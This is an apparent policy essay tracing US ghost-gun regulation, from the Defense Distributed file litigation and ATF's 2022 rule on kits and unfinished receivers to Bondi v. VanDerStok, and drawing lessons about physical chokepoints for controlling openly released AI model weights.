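# From gun files to gun parts: physical chokepoints in ghost-gun law and their lessons for released AI models

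## Gun files that could not be recalled, and the turn to physical parts

A ghost gun is a firearm that has no serial number and was made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer. US federal law uses the term "privately made firearm". Some owners assemble theirs from parts kits sold for home building. Others finish a partly machined piece of metal or plastic, or 3D-print the parts from a computer file. US authorities first tried to stop the files from spreading, which went badly for technical and constitutional reasons. Regulators have since turned to physical items, with rules on kits, unfinished parts, serial numbers and, in some states, the machines used to make guns.

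AI developers have created a similar problem. Some publish the numerical parameters of their models, and once people have downloaded those numbers, nobody can take them back. This has led to interest in controlling what a person would still need after downloading a model, such as made-to-order DNA, certain chemicals or computer chips. How much the gun experience can teach about those controls depends on details of gun law that date back to 1968.

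### One regulated part

Congress passed the Gun Control Act shortly after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the Act in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a decision about parts kits. Congress had found that criminals could too easily get largely untraceable guns, often by ordering them through the mail, which avoided state laws on in-person sales. The Act now requires businesses that import, make or deal in firearms to have a federal license, run a background check before handing a gun to a private buyer, and keep a record of the sale. Importers and manufacturers must also mark each gun with a serial number.

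The background check is meant to keep guns from people who cannot legally have them. The other duties serve tracing. When police recover a gun after a crime, investigators take its serial number to the manufacturer, whose records show where the gun went next, and follow the records from business to business until they reach the first retail buyer. Thousands of police agencies rely on this system, which works only if each gun is marked with a unique number, known as serialization, and each business records that number.

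All of these duties depend on the definition of "firearm". The Act defines it to include any weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive. It also includes "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", which is the part that houses the firing mechanism and usually has a thread at the front to take the barrel. Federal law treats this part as a firearm even on its own, but it does not treat the barrel, trigger or magazine that way. Judge Davis (2016) explained in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* that buying the receiver of an AR-15 rifle may require a background check, while a customer can ordinarily buy the remaining parts anonymously.

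A gun needs a receiver, so if every receiver comes from a licensed factory with a serial number, the government can leave the other parts unregulated. The market in 1968 roughly met that condition. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which administers the Act, has observed that the milling equipment, materials and designs of the time were far too expensive for individuals to make guns practically or reliably.

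The scheme had a gap that mattered little while this remained true. It governs businesses, and a private person may make a gun for personal use without a license or a serial number. Sellers used this gap to market unfinished receivers, often called "80%" receivers, which are pieces of metal or plastic that still need some drilling or cutting before they work. They took the position that an unfinished receiver was not yet a receiver, and therefore not a firearm, so they sold it without a background check, a record or a serial number. The buyer finished it at home with a drill press, a guide called a jig and some machining skill, then added the unregulated parts to make a working rifle with no serial number or record of sale.

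A printed receiver escapes regulation more completely because there is no half-made part to argue about. The buyer purchases only a printer and plastic, which both have many other uses, and the file is what turns the plastic into a receiver.

With parts kits, the unfinished-receiver argument extended to nearly whole guns. Some kits contain everything needed for a pistol, which a buyer can complete in perhaps half an hour with common tools. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded that police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government described its attempts to trace their owners as "almost entirely futile". In 2022, after the federal government had already spent nine years on the gun files, ATF wrote a rule to bring many kits and unfinished receivers under the Act.

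### Export law against a website

Defense Distributed is a Texas organization that publishes gun designs and encourages people to make guns at home. Beginning in 2012, it posted free files for several gun parts and for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made largely of plastic. People downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times within months. The organization's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that its published material has been downloaded millions of times.

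On May 8, 2013, the State Department sent Defense Distributed a letter telling it to take the files down. No federal statute forbade publishing gun designs, so the department relied on the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the president control exports of military goods. Regulations under the Act list the controlled weapons in the United States Munitions List and also control "technical data" about them. The department argued that the files might be technical data about listed firearms, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, which required prior permission that Defense Distributed did not have.

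Violations could bring fines of more than a million dollars and up to twenty years in prison. Defense Distributed removed the files and applied for a ruling on whether the controls covered them. Under the regulations, an answer should take 45 days, but the department took nearly two years and then refused to exempt most of the files. Meanwhile, the original files stayed available on third-party sites such as The Pirate Bay.

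The legal theory concerned foreigners' access to the files, so it fit oddly with the worry about untraceable guns in American cities. Davis noted that publication would without question have been legal if the organization could have limited its audience to US citizens. Defense Distributed was also selling the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that largely automates cutting an unfinished metal receiver into a working one. The department restricted the export of the files that specified what to cut, but not of the machine or its manual.

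Defense Distributed sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it publish while the case went on. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one. The majority sided with the government because the harm from wrongly granting the injunction could not be undone. If the court denied the injunction and Defense Distributed later won, its constitutional rights would have suffered for a time, but it could then publish. If the court granted the injunction and the government later won, the files posted in between "would remain online essentially forever", Judge Davis wrote, so the temporary order would have a permanent effect.

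Defense Distributed replied that the files were already on The Pirate Bay, which is a good answer for those files. The majority responded that the organization planned to release many more, including the milling files for the AR-15 receiver, and that the world was not yet full of people able to make untraceable guns with almost no skill. Because nobody can recall a copy, there is strong reason for caution before files are published, and reason to doubt that a ban will achieve anything afterward.

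The majority took no position on whether the files were protected speech, which Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought was an evasion. She wrote that in nearly forty years of munitions export controls, the department had never tried to enforce them against files posted on the internet. In her view, its demand was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts are particularly suspicious of such requirements. The docket in CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* shows that the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

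### The settlement and its undoing

In April 2018 the government was still telling the trial court that 3D-printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security, but it settled later that month. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the State Department abandoned its earlier positions and agreed to modify the Munitions List temporarily so that the files could be released immediately, and to send Defense Distributed a letter authorizing publication. It did both on July 27, 2018.

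Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle within days. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the department's actions on July 31 and extended the block in August with an injunction in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2018). In his final ruling on November 12, 2019, he held both the modification and the letter unlawful and vacated them (Lasnik, 2019).

The ruling was fairly narrow and concerned how agencies must act. An agency may reverse itself, but it has to give reasons, and the State Department had earlier found that worldwide publication of these files threatened national security. Lasnik wrote that it "must do more than simply announce a contrary position", in a passage that the Washington State Attorney General's Office quoted. The department had also failed to give Congress advance notice. First Amendment Watch pointed out that the judge did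 not address free speech, because the department had never claimed that the First Amendment compelled its reversal.

The ruling had little effect on the files themselves. Larson (2019), in *Trump's Deal Allowing 3D-Printed Guns Online Deemed Illegal*, reported that during the earlier injunction Defense Distributed had kept sending the designs to thousands of customers by ordinary mail. Its lawyer, Chad Flores, said the material was already on the internet "and always will be". Flores had an interest in saying so, but the record since 2013 supports his claim. Defense Distributed tried to appeal, but the appeals court dismissed the attempt, according to a 2021 order reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Appendix Volume II* (2026).

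In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued paired rules that moved most ordinary firearms, and the files for them, from the Munitions List to Commerce's export controls. Commerce kept a license requirement for online files that were ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled mill to produce a firearm, frame or receiver. The states sued again, and another Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the files in March 2020. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the injunction lifted, holding that Congress had shielded such decisions from this kind of court review. Commerce has regulated the files since then.

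It is still export control, though, so it still doesn't restrict distribution within the United States. Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020 with a system that screens visitors before releasing a file. The system turns away anyone outside the country, but Americans in most states can pass.

### New Jersey makes distribution a crime

New Jersey targeted domestic distribution directly. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's public-nuisance and negligence laws unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for New Jersey residents. The organization took the files off its website and mailed them out on USB drives and memory cards that autumn. In November the legislature passed a statute that makes it a crime to print a gun or gun component without a manufacturer's license or registration. The statute also makes it a crime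 to distribute, to an unlicensed and unregistered person in the state, digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make one. Distribution includes giving files away and posting them online. Defense Distributed's screening now also excludes people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the state's actions. The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted several years. A Texas judge sent the claims to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was wrong, and the New Jersey court repeatedly declined to send them back. The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, decided the speech question on February 12, 2026.

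The First Amendment forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts applying it face two easily confused questions: whether an activity counts as speech for constitutional purposes (coverage) and, if it does, whether the government's reasons are good enough to restrict it anyway (protection). Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) is about coverage.

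Three appeals courts had considered whether the First Amendment protects computer code around 2000, and people often cite their rulings for the slogan that code is speech. In *Bernstein*, which the Ninth Circuit later withdrew, a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The court found such code expressive because cryptographers used it to state and test ideas. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger*. It reasoned that programmers communicate through source code as musicians do through a score, so the First Amendment protects source code generally, and a court should consider what the code does only when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. *Corley* concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit treated code that passes between programmers as covered by the First Amendment, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program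 because the law targeted what the code made a computer do.

Krause agreed that code can be speech but refused to presume it, because a program, unlike a musical score, can be used purely to make something happen, without expressing anything. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" therefore falls outside the First Amendment, and whoever invokes the amendment has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Under the opinion, courts should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it conveys, if anything.

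Defense Distributed lost because its complaint supplied almost none of this. The complaint lumped together printable models, PDF documents and plain-text notes about federal gun laws, without explaining which of them could program a printer or what the design files communicated. The trial court had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing facts, but they declined, and the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal. It did not rule out that gun files could be speech, or hold that New Jersey's law would survive if they were. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) read the decision as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if judges find it expressive enough.

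The plaintiffs' best argument is that a design file does not run by itself. Someone must supply a printer, material, further software and some judgment, which makes the file look more like a blueprint than a working program. Krause conceded that such files may not fit neatly into the usual division between code that people read and code that machines read. Blackman and Flores argue that the court considered functionality at the wrong point in the analysis. Under *Junger*, they say, the government would have to justify the restriction, whereas the Third Circuit makes the publisher prove expression before the government has to justify anything. Flores (2026), in *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, complained of a "file-by-file" burden. That seems a fair description of what the ruling demands. A careful plaintiff could probably attempt to meet that burden, but given *Corley*, meeting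 it might not be enough.

The full Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April 2026. On August 10 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it, raising both the transfer dispute and the question of whether code is covered as speech. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, that the Court asked for a response on September 24, and that the state filed its opposition on November 25. The plaintiffs' request was still pending in early December 2026. Even if the plaintiffs won on the speech question, they would establish only the threshold rule they ask for, and the lower courts would still have to decide whether New Jersey's statute stands.

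### Two reasons for leaving files alone

People who say it is pointless or wrong to regulate gun files often object either on practical grounds, because copies cannot be recalled, or on constitutional grounds, because publishing the files may be protected speech.

The practical objection applies only to files that have already been released. It gives no reason to permit the release of new designs, and the Fifth Circuit treated it as a reason to hold them back. The objection also stands whatever the courts decide, because the Liberator files will still be on foreign servers even if New Jersey defeats every challenge to its statute. The state may deter an American publisher with an address and a bank account, which could slow the spread of later designs, but it has no comparable power over an anonymous uploader abroad.

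The constitutional objection also applies to unpublished files, and it would rule out some restrictions that might have worked. It applies only in the United States, where a single Supreme Court decision could remove it.

Regulating objects avoids much of both difficulties. An inspector can find a receiver in a shop, and selling a piece of milled aluminum is not obviously an act of expression. Other legal objections remain, including those based on the constitutional right to bear arms.

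### Why published weights stay published

Today's AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and a comparatively short program then uses them to turn an input into an output. A model has open weights when its developer has published them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, repair a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. It has these powers because users must go through its servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer or a rented one without contacting the developer, and can train it further, including in ways that remove safeguards. Deleting the original download page stops downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies,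 and a corrected version does not overwrite the old one. License terms help only against people whom the developer can identify and sue.

Limiting a model's release to approved users gives little protection against leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown notices did not stop them from circulating. Weights are much larger than gun design files, often many gigabytes, so hosting them is more expensive and easier to notice, but anyone who still has a copy can make more.

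The practical objection therefore applies to weights about as well as it does to gun files. It is less clear that the constitutional objection does, since nobody reads a list of several billion numbers as they might read source code. Another difference affects control, because a gun file is a set of instructions for making the dangerous thing, while the weights are a working component of the AI system itself. Running them takes compute (chips and processing time), and causing physical harm usually requires materials as well.

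### Five questions about a physical chokepoint

A physical chokepoint is a material, part, machine or service that a harmful use requires and that the law can control because few suppliers provide it. The finished receiver was one in 1968. The reasons it worked then and works less well now suggest five questions that apply equally to DNA, chemicals and chips.

1. Is the input necessary? If a person can do the harm without it, controlling it achieves little. Every conventional gun needs a frame or receiver of some kind, which is why Congress could ignore the other parts. No gun needs a commercial parts kit, although a kit makes the job much easier.

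2. Are its suppliers few? A government can license and inspect some number of businesses; it cannot inspect every garage. Receivers once came from factories with costly equipment. Now a consumer printer from an ordinary store can make one, and each owner of a printer is a potential supplier.

3. Can harmful use be told from lawful use? A receiver looks the same whatever its buyer intends, and hobbyists enjoy building the same kits that attract criminals. The Gun Control Act deals with this by checking the buyer's history and keeping a record, which is a rough substitute for knowing what the buyer will do.

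4. Does the law reach it? An object can be necessary, scarce and dangerous and still fall outside the words of a statute, or come from a seller in another country. Unfinished receivers sold freely for years because sellers read "frame or receiver" as stopping short of them.

5. How fast can users substitute? Substitution means switching to an uncontrolled part, supplier or method after the law has controlled one. It is rarely free. Finishing a metal receiver by hand took tools and practice, which kept many people out; the Ghost Gunner removed most of the practice, and printing removed the need for a receiver blank. A control that users can get around in a week is worth much less than one that costs them a year, even if neither stops a determined expert.

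## How the 2022 federal rule regulates kits and unfinished parts

Congress never defined "frame" or "receiver". Soon after the 1968 Act, ATF's predecessor defined both by regulation as the part that houses a gun's hammer, its bolt or breechblock (the piece that closes the rear of the barrel) and its firing mechanism. In a revolver or a break-open shotgun, one piece of metal holds all of these, but an AR-15 divides them between an upper and a lower receiver, and a Glock pistol has no hammer.

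For decades ATF classified the AR-15's lower half as the receiver anyway. Between 2016 and 2020, three federal trial courts read the regulation literally and disagreed. If other courts had followed them, as many as 90 percent of guns in the United States might have had no regulated frame or receiver, according to ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022). That rule replaced the old definition and also covers unfinished parts, which the old one did not mention.

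### A market built on letters

Before 2022, ATF decided case by case when a piece of metal had become a receiver. A manufacturer could send in a sample, and ATF would state in a letter whether it was a firearm. ATF did not consider an AR-15 blank a receiver if nobody had yet milled out the cavity for the trigger and hammer or marked where to drill, which the trade calls indexing or dimpling.

Companies often submitted a bare blank to ATF without the jig, templates or instructions they planned to sell with it, and ATF has acknowledged that it did not consider such items. A company could therefore get a favorable letter for the blank and then sell it in a package that made finishing it easy. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, complained that sellers displayed these letters on their websites. Other commenters pointed out that companies advertised the lack of a serial number and background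 check.

Several supporters of the rule, including California's attorney general, blamed ATF for the market's growth. They said the agency had once considered how quickly and easily a person could finish a part, but switched around 2006 to checking which machining steps remained. ATF denied any change, arguing that the remaining machining largely determines how long the job takes. That argument is only partly convincing, because a jig makes the job faster without removing any of the machining, and ATF had been ignoring jigs.

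### The new definitions

ATF proposed the rule in May 2021 and published the final version on April 26, 2022, effective August 24. The rule changes two definitions, one for each way an object can be a firearm under the Act: as a weapon, or as the frame or receiver of one.

Section 478.11 of ATF's regulations now defines "firearm" to include a kit of weapon parts that is designed to become a working gun, or that someone "may readily" complete, assemble or convert into one. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) presents this definition alongside the one in the Gun Control Act, which is the source of most of the wording. The main addition is the express mention of kits. A kit can qualify even if nothing in it counts as a frame or receiver, because the Act lists weapons and frames as alternatives.

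Section 478.12, ATF's *Definition of Frame or Receiver*, identifies one part of each gun as its frame or receiver. In a handgun, the frame is the part that holds the sear, the catch that keeps the hammer or striker back until the shooter pulls the trigger. In a rifle or shotgun, the receiver is the part that holds the bolt or breechblock. ATF had first proposed to count any part that houses a component involved in firing, which could have given one gun several receivers. Commenters found that confusing, and ATF agreed that the Act is best read to mean a single part.

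If applied strictly, the new test would make the AR-15's upper half its receiver, because the upper half holds the bolt. ATF avoided this by exempting designs it had already classified, so the lower half is still the receiver and manufacturers did not have to move the serial number. The exemption does not help sellers of unfinished parts. Every earlier letter in which ATF concluded that an incomplete part or kit was not a receiver stopped being valid on April 26, 2022. A company that wants a new letter must send ATF the jigs, tools, instructions and marketing materials it supplies to customers.

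### When an unfinished part becomes a receiver

An unfinished part counts as a frame or receiver if it meets two conditions. It must be "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon, and a person must be able to finish it readily. (The regulation also covers parts "designed to" be completed, but ATF's worked examples are nearly all about how readily someone could do it.)

The first condition excludes raw material. An unformed block of metal or a container of liquid polymer could become a receiver, but also many other things. Without this condition, a metal supplier might need a firearms license.

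For the second condition, ATF defined "readily" as describing a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though it need not be the quickest or easiest one available. The definition lists eight factors:

1. Time: how long the work takes.
2. Ease: how hard it is.
3. Expertise: how much knowledge and skill the person needs.
4. Equipment: which tools the person needs.
5. Parts availability: whether anything is missing, and how easily the person can get it.
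6. Expense: what the work costs.
7. Scope: how much of the object has to change.
8. Feasibility: whether the work would damage the object or make it malfunction.

ATF took the factors from court decisions and did not weight them or set a cutoff in minutes or hours. Courts had found starter pistols readily convertible when the job took twelve minutes or less. Under similar wording in the National Firearms Act of 1934, which regulates weapons such as machine guns and silencers, one court reached the same result for a machine gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. Another court found that weapons did not qualify when the work required a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment. A company can be fairly sure that it is selling firearms if its product takes half an hour to finish with a hand drill, but it has much less guidance if the work takes a weekend,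 although it can ask ATF for a classification.

The rule's treatment of accessories is probably its most important change for the unfinished-parts trade. When ATF decides whether a part is a firearm, it may now consider any jigs, molds, tools, instructions or marketing materials that come with the part or that the seller otherwise makes available to the buyer. ATF reasons that a jig does the same job as dimples because both show the buyer where to drill. An AR-15 blank with no interior work begun is therefore unregulated if sold alone, but it is a firearm if the seller includes a compatible jig.

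A practical advantage of this approach is that unlicensed metalworking firms can keep supplying blanks to licensed gun manufacturers, as long as they do not also provide the means to finish the blanks easily.

The rule also leaves a gap when a customer buys a blank from one company and a jig from another, unconnected company. It covers a part "possessed with" a jig, so the customer would apparently then possess a receiver. But neither company would have run a background check, and a private person has no duty to put a serial number on the receiver.

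### Unmarked guns that reach a dealer

ATF could specify what a business must do when it takes in a hobbyist's gun, but could not extend the Act's marking and record-keeping duties from businesses to hobbyists.

A licensed dealer, pawnbroker or manufacturer who takes a privately made firearm into inventory must mark it with a serial number within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. Businesses that already had such guns when the rule took effect got 60 days. The number begins with eight digits of the business's license number, and the business records the manufacturer as "PMF". From then on, removing the number is the same federal crime as filing the number off a factory-made gun.

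Dealers may refuse to accept these guns. They may also adjust or repair one without marking it if they return it to the same person that day. To make engraving services easier to find, ATF amended its definition of "gunsmith" so that a person can get a license just to mark guns for private owners.

Police can trace a gun marked this way to the dealer, whose records can identify the person who brought it in and the person who bought it. That would be a considerable improvement, since ATF connected only about 445 (1 percent) of the roughly 45,240 suspected privately made firearms it tried to trace between 2016 and 2021 to an individual buyer. Those traces mostly succeeded because a dealer had happened to record a number from a factory-made slide or barrel. But the duty applies only to guns that pass through a licensed business, and people who build guns for criminals have good reason to avoid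 such businesses.

The 2022 rule also requires dealers to keep sales records for as long as they stay in business. Since 1985, dealers had been free to destroy them after 20 years. They may still move paper records older than 20 years to a separate warehouse. Guns often last longer than 20 years, and ATF argued that electronic storage had made keeping the records cheap.

### Four objects under the rule

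Suppose a company sells a kit containing an unfinished plastic pistol frame, a jig, drill bits and all the other parts of the pistol. The rule treats the kit as a firearm because the buyer can readily turn its contents into a working gun. The company needs a federal license and must put a serial number on the frame before selling the kit. Whoever sells it to the public must have the buyer complete Form 4473, the federal sales form, then run a background check and keep the record. If the buyer orders from another state, the company must ship the kit to a licensed dealer, who does the check. A buyer who passes may build the pistol at home and has no further duty under the rule. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule's coverage of at least some kits.

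When a company sells an unfinished frame or receiver alone, its duties depend on how far the work has gone. It can sell a solid AR-15 blank, with no jig or instructions, to anyone without holding a license or running a background check. If the company drills or marks even one template hole in the correct place, the blank becomes a receiver, and the company has the same duties as the seller of the kit. Unfinished plastic pistol frames are closer to qualifying as frames under the rule because molding gives them most of their final shape. In a December 2022 open letter, ATF told dealers that unfinished frames like those of Polymer80, then a leading seller of pistol kits, legally counted as frames even without a jig or instructions.

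The supplier of a raw block of polymer has no duties under the rule. The block is not identifiable as part of a weapon, so ATF does not consider how readily someone could finish it, even if it comes with a jig. A customer with a computer-controlled mill can cut a complete frame from such a block, which puts the customer in the same position as someone who prints one.

**A receiver printed at home for personal use.** A finished printed receiver is a firearm, so the "readily" test is not needed. But its maker does not have to get a license, mark it, register it or report it, because the Act's duties fall on businesses. The maker would need a license to start producing receivers for sale, and a dealer who accepted the receiver into inventory would have to mark it. If the maker is barred from having guns, for example because of a felony conviction, possessing the receiver is a crime, but there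 is no transaction at which anyone would check.

California's Department of Justice asked ATF to close this last gap by making owners register their homemade guns. ATF replied that the Act imposes no marking or record-keeping duty on unlicensed people outside the gun business, and that states were free to impose their own. Only Congress could have closed the gap nationally.

### What the rule leaves alone

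Some commenters wanted ATF to regulate computer files for making guns, comparing the files to parts kits. ATF declined because the Act does not cover the information used to make firearms. It did warn that a person who supplies specially designed machine instructions, knowing that the recipient is producing guns for sale without a license, could be guilty of aiding or conspiring in that crime. This liability depends on what the supplier knows about a particular customer, so it would rarely apply to someone who posts a file for the public.

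The rule places no duty on people who make, sell or own 3D printers or milling machines. ATF considers a machine only when a seller supplies it with an unfinished part, and then only as evidence of how easily the buyer could finish that part.

Barrels, triggers, slides and magazines also remain unregulated when a company sells them separately, because Congress narrowed the law in 1968. The previous federal law had covered any part of a firearm, but the Senate Judiciary Committee found it impractical to control each small part, according to ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021), the proposed version of the rule. Because the rule made commercial kits harder to buy anonymously, some buyers now have a reason to print a frame and add these parts to it.

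Most personal gunmaking continues as before. A private owner may occasionally sell an unmarked homemade gun to another resident of the same state if state law allows it and neither person is barred from having guns.

### Costs, benefits and objections

ATF estimated the cost of the rule at $14.3 million a year, using a 7 percent discount rate to spread the costs over time. The estimate was lower because the rule exempted existing designs, so most licensed manufacturers did not have to change their products. ATF did not put a dollar value on the benefits in its summary, but it expected background checks to stop some prohibited people from buying kits and serial numbers to help police solve crimes.

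Some opponents argued that the problem was too small to justify the rule, calculating that privately made firearms were involved in only 0.837 percent of gun deaths. ATF answered that police were recovering more of these guns every year and that the agency did not have to wait for a certain number of crimes before acting. It also said it was common sense that untraceable guns attract criminals. This is a fair argument for acting early, but it doesn't show how many crimes the rule would prevent, especially if people who would have bought kits could get ordinary guns illegally instead.

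ATF received 290,031 comments, about 170,550 of them against the rule and 114,400 in favor. More than half on each side were form letters. The opponents' legal objections mattered more than the totals because later lawsuits raised similar ones.

Most opponents said that ATF was doing Congress's job, and that Congress should amend the Act if it no longer fit modern guns. They also pointed out that in 1986 Congress had narrowed ATF's power from issuing rules it considered "reasonably necessary" to issuing only those that are "necessary". ATF replied that it has authority to make the rules needed to carry out the Act, and that the old definition of "frame or receiver" was itself a regulation. This shows that ATF may define the terms, but it doesn't settle whether an unfinished receiver is a "receiver" in the sense Congress meant, which became the main issue in *VanDerStok*.

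Other commenters said "readily" was so vague that a business could not know whether it was breaking the law. ATF cited decisions going back to the 1970s in which courts had rejected the same complaint about similar wording. It also wrote the exclusion for raw material into the final text and added worked examples of parts that do and do not count. These changes help with parts that are close to raw material or close to finished, but leave the status of parts in between uncertain.

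Gun owners also objected that Americans had made their own guns since the country's founding and that the Second Amendment protected the practice. ATF answered that the rule did not stop anyone from making a gun, and that the Supreme Court had described conditions on the commercial sale of arms as presumptively lawful. It also disputed the history, quoting the legal scholar David Kopel's remark that early firearms "were not like apple pies", because making one took special equipment and skill. Much of ATF's defense relied on decisions that weighed the burden on gun owners against public safety, but in June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected that method in favor of a test based on history, which made the historical dispute more important. In August 2026 a Texas federal judge ruled against the restrictions on kits, citing a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost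 Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*.

Others feared that the marking and retention duties would create a national gun registry. ATF pointed out that dealers keep the sales records while in business, and that federal law forbids the agency to set up a registry by regulation. But when a dealer closes, its records go to ATF's Out-of-Business Records Center. Because the 2022 rule no longer lets dealers destroy their oldest records, the center will eventually receive a dealer's records from its first day onward.

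### Changes since 2022

ATF has since proposed to undo the retention requirement. President Trump ordered a review of federal gun regulations in Executive Order 14206, and on April 29, 2026, ATF released a large package of proposed and final changes. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization And Burden Reduction* (2026), one proposal would replace indefinite retention with a fixed period. ATF asked for comments on whether the period should be 20 or 30 years, and proposed a similar limit for the records it holds from closed businesses. A 20-year limit would restore the rule that applied before 2022, and police would no longer be able to trace some older guns.

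The package did not propose changing the definitions of "firearm" and "frame or receiver". More than a year after the executive order, ATF was still conducting legal reviews of "more technically challenging rules", according to its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on May 7, 2026. The agency said it would publish a proposal on frames and receivers if it found that changes were needed. The August ruling has since barred ATF from enforcing the disputed provisions against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

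## What the courts decided on kits and unfinished parts

Gun manufacturers, home gunsmiths and others sued ATF before its rule took effect, arguing that the Gun Control Act gave the agency no power over parts kits or unfinished frames and receivers. In 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal trial court in northern Texas, agreed and vacated the rule. The Fifth Circuit largely affirmed, holding that the Act never treats a parts kit as a weapon or an unfinished receiver as a receiver, even if the kit is complete or the receiver needs little more work.

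The government warned that this reading would leave criminals nearly as free to get untraceable guns as they were before 1968. On March 26, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The justices decided only what the Act allows. The constitutional objections went back to O'Connor, who ruled in August 2026 that two of the rule's main provisions were unconstitutional.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

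A company that objects to a regulation can bring an as-applied challenge, which asks a court to stop the agency from enforcing the regulation against a particular product or person. It can also bring a facial challenge, which asks the court to throw out the whole regulation and is much harder to win. The government argued that the plaintiffs had to show that the rule itself conflicted with the Act, not just that ATF might go too far in some cases.

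The *VanDerStok* plaintiffs brought a facial challenge. Their briefs did not dispute the government's account of the test for such a challenge, so the Court adopted it for this case without deciding whether it was correct. Under that test, the government did not have to defend every application of the rule. It needed only one kit and one unfinished frame that the Act plainly covered, and Polymer80 sold both.

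### How a kit can be a weapon

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the part of the Act that covers any "weapon" that will fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. A product must therefore be a weapon and meet one of those three conditions.

Gorsuch applied both requirements to Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every component of a Glock-type semiautomatic pistol. ATF had given the kit to a person who had never seen it, and that person built a gun in 21 minutes using common tools and public YouTube videos.

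Gorsuch's argument that the kit is a weapon starts from ordinary speech. "Weapon" is what linguists call an artifact noun, a word for a thing people make, and people usually define such things by their intended function. They often use artifact nouns for unfinished objects when the function is obvious. A writer may ask a friend to read her new novel and hand over an incomplete manuscript, and a shopper may say he bought a table at IKEA when he still has hours of assembly ahead. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought an ordinary speaker could also call the kit a weapon, because its name made its purpose plain.

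He then pointed to the Act's own example of a "weapon", a starter gun, which normally fires blanks at sporting events. A person with no special knowledge needs less than an hour and a power tool from a hardware store to convert one to fire bullets, but the Act treats it as a weapon before anyone has done that work. The Act also covers weapons that someone could readily convert to fire, and those words would be pointless if only working guns counted.

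The starter gun also set the standard for the second requirement. Manufacturers deliberately block its barrel, so it cannot fire a bullet and is not designed to. The Act can therefore cover it only because it is readily convertible. Converting one takes less than an hour of unskilled work with everyday tools, so that much work must count as ready conversion, and the Polymer80 kit took no more time, skill or equipment.

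Under this reasoning, an hour is short enough. The Court did not adopt one hour as a limit, and its reasoning does not imply that two hours or a weekend is too long.

Gorsuch acknowledged that his argument would not cover every kit, and compared the difficulty of drawing a line to the problem of the heap. Someone who keeps removing grains from a heap of sand will eventually have no heap, but it is hard to say which grain made the difference. Just as a few lines of prose are not a novel and a pile of unfinished logs is not a table, some kits will be too incomplete or too awkward to assemble to be fairly called weapons. The Court left those kits for future cases.

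It also recorded ATF's concession that this part of the Act did not let the agency regulate triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines sold on their own. ATF also conceded that this part gave it no general power over weapon parts, regardless of how complete or hard to assemble they were.

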